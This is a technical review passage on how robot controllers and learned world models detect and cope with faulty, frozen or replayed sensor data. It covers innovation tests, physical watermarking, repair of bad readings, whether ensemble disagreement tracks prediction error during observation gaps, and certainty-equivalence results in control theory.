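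Removing the filter would not be safe, because altimeters sometimes malfunction. In June 2025, ispace lost its second lander, and Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that problems with the craft's speed and an altitude sensor probably caused the crash.

A better rule would make rejection temporary. If several rejected readings in a row agree with each other and with the machine's known motion, the monitor could reset the estimate to match them. This would probably have helped HAKUTO-R, whose altimeter should have continued to show a steady descent after the cliff. The rule would not distinguish a correct sensor from one with a constant offset, since both give consistent readings. Telling them apart requires a second source of information, such as another kind of altimeter.

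Zollicoffer and colleagues' reconstruction test doesn't use the agent's prediction, so it accepts a clear image no matter how far the agent's estimate has drifted. For the same reason, it would probably miss an old frame. A monitor that compares readings with predictions can detect stale data but may keep rejecting a good sensor after the estimate drifts, so a robot probably needs both kinds of check.

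### Frozen and replayed readings

A frozen sensor can pass the innovation test indefinitely. In the earlier example, the sensor froze at a reading of 1 while the pole kept falling, and a filter with the correct growth factor kept updating on that reading. With the sensor noise from that example, the frozen readings never score above 1, the average for a healthy sensor, because the filter's estimate settles close to the frozen value and each repeated reading is near the filter's prediction. If the sensor started working again after ten steps, its first correct reading would score about 48, and the test would reject it.

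Something similar could happen in a world model, whose memory would fill with copies of the same image. If the robot is moving, the first frozen frames should differ from the model's predictions, but the model may gradually come to predict a still scene. The policy's behaviour may give no immediate warning either, since Suh and colleagues found that commands stayed almost normal for about a second under a frozen wrist camera.

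The monitor therefore needs evidence from outside the frozen stream. *ActFovea* uses the robot's joint readings to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image, then checks whether the gripper is there and has moved as expected. It also checks timestamps and compares each image with recent ones to estimate any lag. These checks help show whether the feed is stale or the robot has merely paused.

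When images arrived late, *ActFovea* shifted them to line up with the robot's current position. This raised the π0 model's success rate on simulated tasks from 76.2% to 86.0%, compared with about 93% without delay. *ActFovea*'s check of the images against the joint readings is weakest when the arm is still. If someone moves the cup then, a frozen image will still agree with the joint readings but show the cup in its old position.

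An attacker can create the same problem deliberately. In a *replay attack*, someone records sensor data while a machine is running normally, then feeds the recording to the controller while interfering with the machine. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) explains that these attacks are hard to detect because the recording has nearly the same statistics as real readings. A recording is harder to detect than a frozen frame because it changes over time and contains realistic noise.

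The main defence is a *physical watermark*, a small random signal that the controller adds to its own commands. Real readings should show the machine's response to the latest signal, while a recording shows its response to an earlier one. The 2020 paper tests for this mismatch by adding up evidence over time, so that even a small discrepancy can eventually trigger an alarm. Because the signal also disturbs the machine, *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues) treats the choice of signal as a trade-off between detecting attacks and controlling the machine well.

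The same idea should reveal an accidental freeze. If a paused arm makes a tiny random movement and the gripper doesn't move in the picture, the camera is probably frozen. A robot that only needs to guard against faults might need just an occasional deliberate movement, which would disturb it less than constant nudging.

### Repairing bad readings

A monitor can also try to repair a faulty reading. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated robot arms whose surroundings or sensors changed partway through a task. They ran each case twice, with identical actions up to the moment of the change, which they made in only one of the runs. All fourteen policies did worse after the changes. Sudden sensor noise was especially damaging for one policy, Fast-WAM, whose success rate fell from 43.4% to 0.3%.

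In the repair test, a quality check estimated the noise in each image and looked for black rectangles before the image reached a policy called X-VLA. If the check found enough of either, it filled in the rectangles and smoothed the noise. The policy stayed the same. The table shows success rates over 300 cases.

| Image processing | No added fault | Fault during the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 40.7% |
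| Repair every image | 68.3% | 47.3% |
| Repair only images that fail the check | 67.0% | 47.7% |

The check flagged every fresh batch of images after the fault began, and only 1.4% of fresh batches in runs with no added fault. But repairing the flagged images recovered only about a quarter of the lost performance. Repair led to success in 33 attempts that would have failed, but caused 12 to fail that would have succeeded. Repairing every image did about as well, so there is no evidence from this experiment that choosing when to repair improved success, although skipping clean images saved some computing time.

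The detection result is also narrow, because the check tested only for the two defects that the experiment added, extra noise and black rectangles. A frozen frame has neither and would pass. Zhang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a more general monitor that would compare each new observation with the model's prediction and then continue, request a new plan or stop.

Another approach is to look for faults through their effect on the robot's actions. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, using only the inputs and outputs of a walking policy for a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot. A constant error of 0.3 radians per second in one gyroscope reading stopped the robot from walking in all 16 trials.

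The monitor contains a simple imitation of the policy, but the original policy still chooses every action. The imitation predicts each joint command as a regular gait plus a sum of corrections, one from each sensor. When the total correction is unusual for that point in the stride, the monitor finds the sensor that pushes it furthest in the abnormal direction. It then replaces that sensor's reading with a typical value for the same point in the stride, or subtracts an estimated offset if the reading normally varies little.

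The tests covered 37 faults, including stuck readings, offsets, drift and dropouts, and the repair was run on 20 of them. The table shows how often the robot walked properly in 640 episodes.

| Method | Episodes with proper walking |
|---|---|
| No repair | 259 |
| Diagnosis from earlier faulty runs, then repair | 429 |
| Detection, diagnosis and repair during the run | 382 |
| Repair with the faulty sensor known in advance | 451 |

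Diagnosis from earlier runs came close to the result obtained when the correct sensor was known in advance, and the online version raised no alarms in 64 episodes without a fault. A simpler detector, which counted readings outside their normal range, never raised an alarm, though its threshold was strict and a different one might have worked better. A slightly unusual reading can have a large effect on the policy, so it makes sense to judge sensors by their effect on the policy's actions.

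An imitation of the policy can predict its normal actions accurately and still be a poor monitor. A set of decision trees predicted those actions as accurately as the structured version did, but identified only 5 of the 37 faults, while the structured version identified 27.

These results call for caution. Ziegler and colleagues chose ten of the faults partly because an early version of their method did well on them, and the gains were larger on those faults. The monitor also needed at least 5.5 seconds before it could raise an alarm, and some robots had already fallen by then. Finally, the repair relies on walking being repetitive. When a joint sensor is stuck, the typical reading for that point in the stride is a reasonable substitute, but an arm reaching for a cup has no such typical reading because the cup may be anywhere.

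### Watching the policy's plans

Some monitors check whether the policy keeps changing its plan, rather than checking the sensors. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes Sentinel, a monitor for policies that produce chunks of future actions. Consecutive chunks overlap in time, so they contain separate plans for the same moments. Sentinel samples many possible chunks each time and measures how much their distribution over the overlap differs from the previous one. It adds up these differences over the task and raises an alarm when the total gets too high.

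Comparing distributions is important because a policy may have several good options. If it can go left or right around an obstacle, two sampled actions could differ completely even though the distribution has not changed. A policy that actually keeps switching between left and right is likely to hit the obstacle.

On a simulated box-closing task, the consistency check correctly classified 96% of runs as successes or failures. Checks that looked for unfamiliar images did much worse when the boxes had unusual sizes, because the robot can often succeed despite an unfamiliar image. The policy succeeded in 41% of those runs, but every one of these checks raised a false alarm in all the successful ones.

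The consistency check often misses policies that are consistently wrong. In tests designed to produce such failures, it caught only 44% of them. Agia added a second monitor, a general vision-language model that checks video of the robot for signs of progress. Together the two monitors caught 93%, with slightly more false alarms. On a real robot pushing a chair, they detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The video model took about 14 seconds to respond in these tests, so it can detect a stalled robot but can't prevent a collision.

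None of these tests involved a sensor fault, and a frozen camera might be a difficult case. The policy would receive the same image each time and might keep proposing roughly the same movement. Agia lists constant output among the failures the consistency check can't detect. The video model wouldn't help either if its only view came from the frozen camera.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the controller can do something better than carry on. The mildest response is to move more slowly and execute fewer actions before taking a new observation. *ActFovea* does this when its evidence of a fault is weak, and holds still or stops when the evidence is strong. Matching the response to the evidence limits the disruption from a false alarm.

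If the monitor can identify the faulty camera, it can remove that camera's influence. Suh and colleagues replaced the faulty camera's input with an average computed from normal training images. This made π0.5's movements safer when a camera froze. With a frozen scene camera, for example, the version without proprioception exceeded a joint speed limit in 0.03% of steps, down from 3.98%. When the scene camera's image was black, the replacement raised the success rate of the version with proprioception from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also doubled the share of episodes in which the arm displaced other objects, from 6.7% to 13.3%. The black image had made the arm move less, and the replacement got it moving again without giving it a current view of the scene.

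The robot could also look again from another position, or hand over to a different controller. *ForkCast* (2026) treats this as a choice between continuing, moving the camera and correcting the arm's motion, because none of these is right in every case. A new view helps if something is blocking the camera, but not if the image has frozen. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) uses failure predictions to trigger a small, separate recovery controller. A recovery controller needs its own reliable information, or it will act on the same bad estimate as the policy it replaced.

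Even a simple emergency manoeuvre depends on the state estimate. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to respond cautiously, such as by pulling over, when it met something outside its training. The car always failed when it had no special response. It failed 63% of the time when it attempted the manoeuvre but kept feeding the strange images into its memory, and 8% of the time when a monitor kept those images out.

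Stopping, like waiting for data, suits a robot arm over a table if it keeps its grip on what it is carrying. It doesn't suit a walking robot with two feet in the air, or a helicopter, which needs a working estimate of its motion just to hover. The HAKUTO-R lunar lander had almost stopped when it ran out of fuel, 5 kilometres too high. For machines like these, engineers have to design a fallback that works with the remaining sensors and starts while the estimate is still good enough to carry it out.

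## Does reported uncertainty grow with the error when observations stop?

A controller that has lost its camera could use its uncertainty estimate to decide when to slow down or stop, but only if that estimate rises as its predictions get worse. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the RSSM and found that the error kept growing while ensemble disagreement stayed low or even fell. This is the most direct evidence so far, and it suggests that disagreement is an unreliable warning during a long gap in observations. Two other groups have since reported good results with different signals, but neither tested a controller that had to act while its observations were missing.

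### Fifty steps without observations

Berger and colleagues trained Dreamer agents from images on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. They trained five agents per task with different random seeds, using both the original RSSM and a later version whose random part is categorical instead of Gaussian. Alongside each RSSM, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict its next state from the current state and action. They measured the ensemble's disagreement as a divergence between the predicted distributions. This measure comes from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), which used it to end a model's predictions early where the model seemed unreliable.

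The main test had four steps:

1. For each agent, they chose the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts, and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts.
2. From each start, the RSSM predicted 50 steps ahead using only its prior. The policy chose every action from the predicted state. They repeated this ten times per start.
3. An extra decoder, trained with the RSSM, turned the predicted states into body positions.
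4. They ran the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

For comparison, they made one-step predictions with a new observation at every step. Predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and those from unfamiliar starts improved as the observations corrected the state. Both tests used the same decoder, so a poor decoder is unlikely to explain the errors in the main test.

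Without observations, the error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. From familiar starts, the ensemble's disagreement stayed low and roughly flat for all 50 steps. From unfamiliar starts, it began high, correctly signaling an unusual situation, but soon dropped to the level seen from familiar starts while the error kept growing. An engineer who watched only the disagreement would conclude that the model had recovered. Both versions of the RSSM behaved this way.

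Berger and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator, using 1,000 random starts per agent. The predictions were accurate with observations but consistently too high without them, so a drop in predicted reward would not be a reliable warning either.

Berger and colleagues suggest that an RSSM's predictions drift towards states that were common in its training data, whether or not the real body goes there. If a cheetah starts in an odd posture, the model might soon predict that it is running normally. A trained agent is often doing well in these common states, which would also explain the inflated rewards.

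The evidence for this drift is qualitative. Berger and colleagues compressed the model's states to two dimensions and plotted how they moved, using the best agent for each task. The path from an unfamiliar start bent towards the busiest routes. But these paths were selected, and a two-dimensional plot can leave out much of a state made of 230 numbers. They describe the plots as observations, not definitive findings. The growing error and the low disagreement were measured, so they hold even if this explanation is wrong.

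### How close the test is to a sensing gap

In Berger and colleagues' test, the RSSM drew each state from the prior, as an RSSM with the right switching rule would during a total sensing gap. How actions are chosen matters just as much. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes error that accumulates inside a model from the further error that arises when an executed action changes the real state. Tests on recordings, such as the one with RWM-U, capture only the error inside the model. Berger and colleagues' policy chose its actions from the predicted state alone, and the simulator executed them, so the measured error is close to what an agent's state estimate would have during a 50-step blackout.

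Berger and colleagues studied imagination, not failed sensors, so their setup differs in some ways from a real sensor gap. Some of their unfamiliar starts came from earlier predictions, whereas a real gap starts from a state the agent estimated from observations. Nothing outside the agent disturbed the simulated bodies. The agents also had no second sensor, and even a few joint readings might have kept the prediction closer to the truth. All four tasks were simulated, and the results cover only one family of world models.

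The choice of starting states may also exaggerate the fall in disagreement. If states are chosen because they have the highest values of a noisy measure, the next values will tend to be lower by chance alone. The same effect should have made disagreement rise from the familiar starts, which had the lowest values, but it stayed flat there while the error grew. The result from familiar starts is therefore the more convincing of the two. It is also more worrying, because most gaps in observations will probably begin in ordinary situations.

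### How models can agree on a wrong prediction

In this test, all five networks predicted each step from the same RSSM state, so their differences could not accumulate. Running the networks separately may not solve the problem, even though it made the spread grow in the earlier example of the falling pole. A small example illustrates why, though Berger and colleagues do not propose it as their mechanism.

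Suppose the true state starts at 2 and grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step. Three models have wrongly learned that it shrinks, with factors of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest prediction, first with each model continuing from its own last prediction, then with all three continuing from the middle model's.

| Steps | True state | Middle model | Gap, models run separately | Gap, shared starting point | Error of middle model |
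|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 5.3 |

By step 20 the gap between the separately run models is less than a third of what it was at step 1, and their error is about ten times larger. If the factors are $a-\delta$, $a$ and $a+\delta$, and the state starts at $x_0$, the gap between separately run models after $n$ steps is roughly

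$$2\,\delta\, n\, a^{\,n-1} x_0 .$$

The factor $n$ reflects differences adding up over the steps, and $a^{n-1}$ reflects how much the models amplify or shrink their inputs. When $a$ is above 1, both factors make the gap grow, as with the falling pole. When $a$ is below 1, the gap starts to shrink after a few steps, here after about the fifth. The formula doesn't include the true growth factor, so the gap depends only on what the models have learned.

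Adding up the one-step gaps would not help much. With the shared starting point, the running total never falls, but it also never exceeds 0.4, because each gap is only 80% of the one before. A Kalman filter with the same wrong factor of 0.80 has a similar problem. With a noise variance $q$ of 0.01, its standard deviation levels off at about 0.17, however long observations are missing.

The gap between the three models' predictions should shrink if the true state is settling to one point, like a marble in a bowl. The predictions alone can't show whether it is, because these models would produce the same numbers either way.

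Ensembles are supposed to avoid this because their members make different mistakes. But the five networks in *Biased Dreams* all learned from states encoded by a single RSSM, so they may well have shared its errors.

### Too much randomness and too little disagreement

These results are compatible with Becker and Neumann's finding that RSSMs overestimate aleatoric uncertainty, which is the random noise that the model adds at each step. Berger and colleagues based their RSSM on Becker and Neumann's implementation, but they measured how much several networks disagree about the next state. A model can add too much noise even when the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

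The example above can include both. Suppose the true noise at each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, and all three models estimate it at 0.3. After one step, the middle model's standard deviation is 0.3 and its average error is 0.5, so the extra noise covers much of the error. These figures grow to 0.47 and 1.9 after five steps, and to 0.50 and 5.3 after twenty. The error is then more than ten standard deviations, even though the model assumes three times the true noise.

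Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the RSSM learns its internal states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone can't solve it. They list several changes that might help, including more principled inference (citing Becker and Neumann), but they tested none of them.

### Models of directly measured states

Disagreement has tracked error more reliably in models that predict measured quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, than in models that predict an internal code learned from images. In Berger and colleagues' example, an ensemble of the first kind modeled a simulated cheetah. Its predictions became unstable from an unfamiliar starting state, so error and disagreement were both high. This is one model on one task, but disagreement also followed the trend of the error in the RWM-U test on a walking robot.

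One plausible reason for the difference is that predicted joint speeds can become extreme, and separately trained networks will usually drift in different directions. An RSSM's state is a learned code, and training may leave it few ways to represent anything far from the data. In the later version, each random variable must take one of 32 categories, so it can't take an extreme value.

When states are measured, the usual worry is that predictions spread too much. A common way to predict with an ensemble is trajectory sampling, in which a randomly chosen member makes each prediction. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the differences between members then act as extra noise, and the predicted paths soon spread out further than the real ones. Their method, Infoprop, separates this noise from the real randomness. At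 each step it calculates how uncertain the true next state remains, given what the model predicted, and adds this to a running total. It stops predicting when either the uncertainty at a single step or the total exceeds a limit.

A running total like this would be useful in a sensing gap because it keeps earlier uncertainty even when the latest step looks familiar. But Infoprop assumes that the ensemble's average prediction has negligible bias wherever the method uses the model. The three shrinking models badly violate that assumption, averaging 0.80 when the true value is 1.05. The number they predict is also measured directly, so having measured states doesn't guarantee that disagreement will track error. *Towards Safe World Models* cites work on COMBO, a method for learning from recorded data, which reported that explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance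 in some settings.

### Disagreement in other latent models

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested disagreement in latent world models other than RSSMs. One set was five PreJEPA models, which predict the features that a fixed image network extracts from each frame. Across many situations in the cheetah task, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.678 when the actions came from a trained policy, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. In a follow-up, the correlation weakened as either the starting situation or the actions moved away from the training data, which is where a warning would be most useful.

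Two other kinds of model did better on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations, with correlations of 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWorldModel. These figures don't conflict with *Biased Dreams*, because Vakalis looked only five steps ahead and compared different situations the same number of steps ahead. Disagreement can separate risky situations from safe ones well after five steps and still fail to rise over the next forty-five.

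Vakalis also found partial support for the drift towards familiar states. PreJEPA's predictions for different actions were too similar, and they moved towards the training data and away from what really happened. But the results did not pass the full test for attraction that Vakalis had specified in advance, and Vakalis does not attribute them to the cause Berger and colleagues propose.

Combining disagreement with a measure of how far a state lies from the training data helped slightly with PreJEPA. When Vakalis applied the same formula to the other models, the correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 for TD-MPC2 and from 0.417 to 0.388 for LeWorldModel. Such a measure would be particularly risky in a sensing gap if the predictions drift back towards familiar states, because it would then indicate low uncertainty even if the error was large.

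### Measuring the evidence behind a prediction

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a signal that depends on how much experience supports a prediction. Their method applies to models with categorical states, such as the later Dreamers. These models compute a score for each category and convert the scores into probabilities. Wen and colleagues convert the scores into amounts of evidence as well. If the total evidence is $S$, the *doubt* is

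$$u = \frac{W}{W+S},$$

where $W$ is a constant, usually 2. In a simple table of counts, $S$ would be the number of times the agent had tried an action in a situation. After eight tries the doubt would be 0.2, and for an untried combination it would be 1, even if the situation and the action were each familiar. A neural network isn't a table, so training adds a constant pull towards zero evidence, which observed transitions have to counteract.

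The doubts then combine into a *trust* value for the whole prediction:

$$C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1-u_k}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is the lowest doubt the model can report. Trust can fall but never recover. In Wen and colleagues' example, the doubt is 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 at every other step. Trust drops to 0.61 and then 0.37, and stays at 0.37 although the later steps look familiar.

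This addresses half of the problem in *Biased Dreams*, which Wen and colleagues cite. After an unfamiliar start, the early doubt would keep trust lower even if the predictions drifted back to familiar states. After a familiar start there is less protection, because trust stays near 1 while the error grows if every step looks well supported. In practice the doubt is rarely that low. In one trained model it averaged 0.096 over 24 predicted steps, which would reduce trust to about 0.11 by the end. Trust therefore falls partly because the number of predicted steps grows, which may be better than a signal that stays flat.

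In a test where a simulated cheetah fell 20 times, an alarm based on the agent's doubt sounded before every fall, typically four steps ahead, while one based on the entropy of the same predictions never did. The result doesn't show how often the alarm would sound without a fall. The model also appears to have received new frames throughout, so the result concerns unusual situations that the agent can see. The same is true of a maze test in which an agent turned back when its doubt stayed high, and reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

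Other experiments did withhold frames from the model. In one, Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in a prediction with random ones and measured how much each signal rose. For models based on DreamerV3, the table shows the ratio of each signal under random actions to its value under the original actions, so 1 means no response. The ensemble has five networks that predict the next state, similar to Berger and colleagues' ensemble.

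| Task | Doubt | Entropy | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Cheetah | 2.33 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| Pendulum | 1.33 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Crafter (a survival game) | 1.49 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Disagreement hardly responded, which fits Berger and colleagues' results. Applying the doubt formula to an ordinary Dreamer didn't work either, giving ratios between 0.70 and 1.00. The signal therefore requires the extra training, and an engineer could not simply add it to an existing controller.

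In another experiment, Wen and colleagues ran 48 predictions of 40 steps each in the walker task, using random actions. The median doubt passed its alarm line within ten steps, and nine in ten predictions were above the line by the end. The predicted states moved far away from familiar ones, even in the ordinary Dreamer, whereas Berger and colleagues saw the opposite. The difference may come from the actions, since random actions keep pushing a prediction into unfamiliar states, while a trained policy tends to steer it back towards normal behaviour. A controller in a sensing gap would use its trained policy, so its predictions would probably behave more like those in *Biased Dreams*.

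The most relevant test compared the signals with actual prediction errors. Wen and colleagues discarded the fifth of predicted steps with the lowest trust and measured how much the average error of the rest fell. Predictions for later steps usually have larger errors, so discarding the latest steps worked about as well on three tasks. To remove the effect of elapsed time, they then compared only steps equally far ahead. Over ten training runs, discarding steps by trust reduced the average error by 11.0%, and discarding them by entropy reduced it by 3.6%. Trust therefore carries some information about error beyond elapsed time, but not much. This comparison did not include ensemble disagreement. The predictions covered only 15 steps, and Wen and colleagues never tested the trust signal in an agent that had to act without observations.

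### Predicting hallucinations

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are the most optimistic about detecting bad predictions. By a hallucination they mean a predicted video that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, such as a ball in the game Pong that jumps back into play after a point. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters, based on the fourth Dreamer, on 200 simulated tasks, and tested three signals that need no extra training:

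- *Round-trip residual*: decode the predicted state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how much the state has changed.
- *Flow instability*: the model produces each frame by refining random noise in several stages, so measure how much its answer still changes in the later stages.
- *Inter-seed variance*: predict the same frame from several different random starting points and measure the spread.

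All three signals rise when a scene has more motion, so Hansen and Wang divided each signal by the amount of motion. They then compared the signals with the quality of open-loop predictions on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with prediction quality, which is high for such a varied set of tasks. The residual was also higher on tasks outside the training data, averaging 3.86 on ten of these and 1.33 on ten familiar tasks.

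The signals correlated with error even though the model received no new frames during these predictions. But the correlation compares different sequences, many from different tasks. It shows that the signals can identify tasks and scenes that the model predicts badly, but not that they rise during a single prediction as its error grows. The amount of motion was about as good as the signals at identifying tasks where the model did no better than repeating the last frame. It scored 0.93, and the three signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance.

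If Berger and colleagues are right about the drift towards familiar states, the round-trip residual could miss it, because a wrong prediction of a familiar scene should change little when decoded and re-encoded. Hansen and Wang describe a related failure in which the model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. Inter-seed variance has a different weakness, because all its samples come from one model and share its learned errors.

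The two groups also disagree about the cause. Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from a shortage of training data, and they reduced it by sampling rare tasks more often and collecting data where their signals were high. Berger and colleagues blame the model's design. Their model's errors grew even from familiar starting points, which is hard to explain by a shortage of training data alone. Both groups could be right, since their models are very different. Hansen and Wang's model predicts video frames with a transformer and has no RSSM.

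Hansen and Wang did run a controller that acted for short periods without new images. It planned 32 steps ahead and made a new plan every 16 steps, so each plan's later actions relied on an observation up to 15 steps old. They reported the controller's task performance, but not whether the three signals rose between plans. They also left open whether their results hold for real robots with noisy sensors and only a partial view of the scene.

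## Does good control need an uncertainty estimate, or only a good state estimate?

A good state estimate is enough for some control problems, provably so for one well-known class. It is not enough when a small error could be disastrous, or when the controller can choose to gather more information. Experiments with learned controllers rarely offer that choice, which may be why they often show little benefit from an explicit uncertainty estimate.

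### When the best guess is enough

Suppose the controller can push the leaning pole from the Kalman filter example with a command $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t.$$

The disturbance $w_t$ has variance $q$, and the controller's belief about the current lean has mean $m$ and variance $P$. The controller wants to minimise the square of the next lean plus a charge $cu^2$ for effort. Its expected cost is

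$$(am+u)^2 + cu^2 + a^2P + q.$$

The last two terms don't contain $u$, so no command can change them. The best command, $u = -am/(1+c)$, depends only on the mean. With $a = 1.1$, $c = 0.1$ and an estimated lean of 1, it is −1 whether the standard deviation is 0.10 or 1.60. The greater uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0.13 to 3.2, but measuring it would not help the controller choose a better command.

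The argument extends to many steps as long as commands can't affect the controller's later uncertainty. In a standard Kalman filter they can't, because the variance equation contains no commands. This result is called *certainty equivalence*. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* that the optimal controller takes the rule that would be best if it could see the state and applies it to the mean of its belief. A related result, the *separation principle*, lets engineers design the estimator and the controller separately without losing performance.

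The proof assumes linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, noise that adds to the state and the readings, and commands that don't change the quality of the observations. Gaussian noise matters mainly because it lets a Kalman filter compute the mean exactly.

A learned controller may break these conditions because its model of the dynamics is uncertain. Suppose the effect of the push is uncertain, so that the next lean includes $bu$ instead of $u$, where $b$ averages 1 and has variance $s^2$. The best command becomes $-am/(1+s^2+c)$. If $b$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best command in the example shrinks from −1 to about −0.8. The controller should push more gently because a stronger push now adds more uncertainty to the next lean.

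### Certainty equivalence during a sensing gap

Certainty equivalence can hold even when observations are missing. In *Separation is Optimal for LQR under Intermittent Feedback*, Etcibasi, Koksal and Ekici (2026) studied a sensor that may send only a limited number of readings to a controller, each arriving at least one step late. They proved that the best command is still a fixed multiple of the mean, and that the multiplier doesn't depend on when the sensor sends its readings. They also cite earlier work that reached the same control law for packets lost at random.

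The proof has to account for what the controller can learn from silence. If the sensor sent a reading only after a large push to the right, hearing nothing would suggest that no such push had happened, and the controller should move its estimate to the left. Etcibasi and colleagues showed that the best sensor avoids this by sending a reading when the disturbance accumulated since the last one passes the same threshold in either direction, so silence doesn't shift the estimate. The likely size of the error therefore matters for deciding when to send data, but not for choosing the command.

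Their proof covers a single state variable and disturbances that are equally likely in both directions. It also assumes that the controller's movements don't cause the gap in observations. A robot arm that blocks its own camera violates that assumption, because a different movement would have kept the view clear.

For non-linear systems, acting on the best guess is usually not optimal, but Bozkurt and colleagues bound how much worse than optimal it can be. The bound grows with the expected estimation error, and it is small if nearby states incur similar penalties and lead to similar futures. In one of their examples, the controller treats its latest reading as the true state. If good readings are within 1 cm of the truth, bad ones are within 20 cm, and at most 10% are bad, the expected error is at most 2.9 cm.

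That 10% has to hold whatever has happened so far, so the guarantee is much weaker in a long gap. If the controller has evidence that its camera failed ten steps ago, the chance of a bad reading is close to 100% and the limit on the error rises to 20 cm. A controller that uses only the best guess may still be the best one an engineer can build, because computing even a nearly optimal policy from the full belief is intractable in general.

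### A vehicle near a drop

The guarantee helps little near a cliff, where moving one centimetre can make the difference between no damage and a wrecked vehicle. Suppose the state estimate puts a vehicle 1.0 m from a drop, with Gaussian error. The table compares two standard deviations for that error. The last column shows the standard deviation after one more reading from a sensor accurate to 0.2 m.

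| Standard deviation | Chance of being over the drop | Distance needed for a 1-in-1,000 chance | Standard deviation after one more reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.6 m | 0.14 m |
| 0.8 m | 11% | 2.5 m | 0.19 m |

The vehicle can safely move almost 40 cm closer with the smaller error, but should back away by about 1.5 m with the larger one. A controller that receives only the best guess has to do the same thing in both cases.

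An engineer could avoid this problem by always keeping the vehicle 2.5 m from the edge. That is safe in both cases and needs no uncertainty estimate, but the vehicle could never work closer than that, even with perfect sensors. A margin that grew with the age of the last reading would waste less space, but it would be an uncertainty estimate, and a crude one because it would depend only on elapsed time.

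### Slowing down and looking again

The last column of the table shows why a controller should also use uncertainty to decide when to take another reading. One more reading would cut the larger standard deviation by about three quarters but the smaller one by less than a third, so stopping to take it is clearly worthwhile in the first case and probably a waste of time in the second. Slowing down has similar value because it gives new data time to arrive before the vehicle commits to an action.

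A controller built on certainty equivalence would not look again in either case. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that such a controller never takes a sensing action that carries a penalty, because it treats its estimate as free of error and so assigns no value to new information. For the same reason, it would not make the small deliberate movement that can reveal a frozen camera, since that movement takes effort and does nothing for the task.

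Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, measured how much this can cost. In their system, each reading is the hidden state multiplied by the command, plus noise. A large command therefore gives a clear reading, and a command of zero gives pure noise. (A robot gripping a soft object is in a similar position, since it can't feel how stiff the object is without squeezing.)

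A certainty-equivalent controller can get stuck in this system. When its estimate is near zero it issues a tiny command, learns almost nothing, and keeps its estimate near zero. If it starts with an estimate of exactly zero, it does nothing forever and performs no better than a plan fixed in advance. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues fixed this with a controller that occasionally adds a deliberate push. It does so when three conditions hold:

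1. It has not pushed recently.
2. Its estimate is close to zero.
3. Its variance is close to what it would be with no observations at all.

Whether the pushes pay off depends on how informative the readings are. In a system whose state shrinks by 10% per step, with equal charges for the state and for effort, their formulas give the following ranges for a measure of information strength:

| Information strength | Result |
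|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | No controller gains more than a fixed amount over a plan made in advance |
| 0.12 to 0.87 | Deliberate pushes bring a gain that keeps growing with time, but certainty equivalence gains only a fixed amount |
| Above 3.4 | Certainty equivalence also brings a growing gain |

The proofs cover only stable systems with one state variable, and they leave the ranges in between open. But the middle range is wide, and a controller that ignores its own uncertainty there loses more the longer it runs. A timer could trigger the pushes without a variance estimate, though it would waste some of them when the estimate was already good.

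### Giving a policy more than the best guess

Experiments with learned policies give more support to using only the best guess. Luis trained agents with a Kalman filter layer on nine simulated control tasks, with noise added to every observation. The policy received either the layer's mean alone or both its mean and variance. Agents that received only the mean did best overall. The layer still needed its variance to compute the gain, which suggests that the estimator needs an uncertainty estimate even when the policy doesn't.

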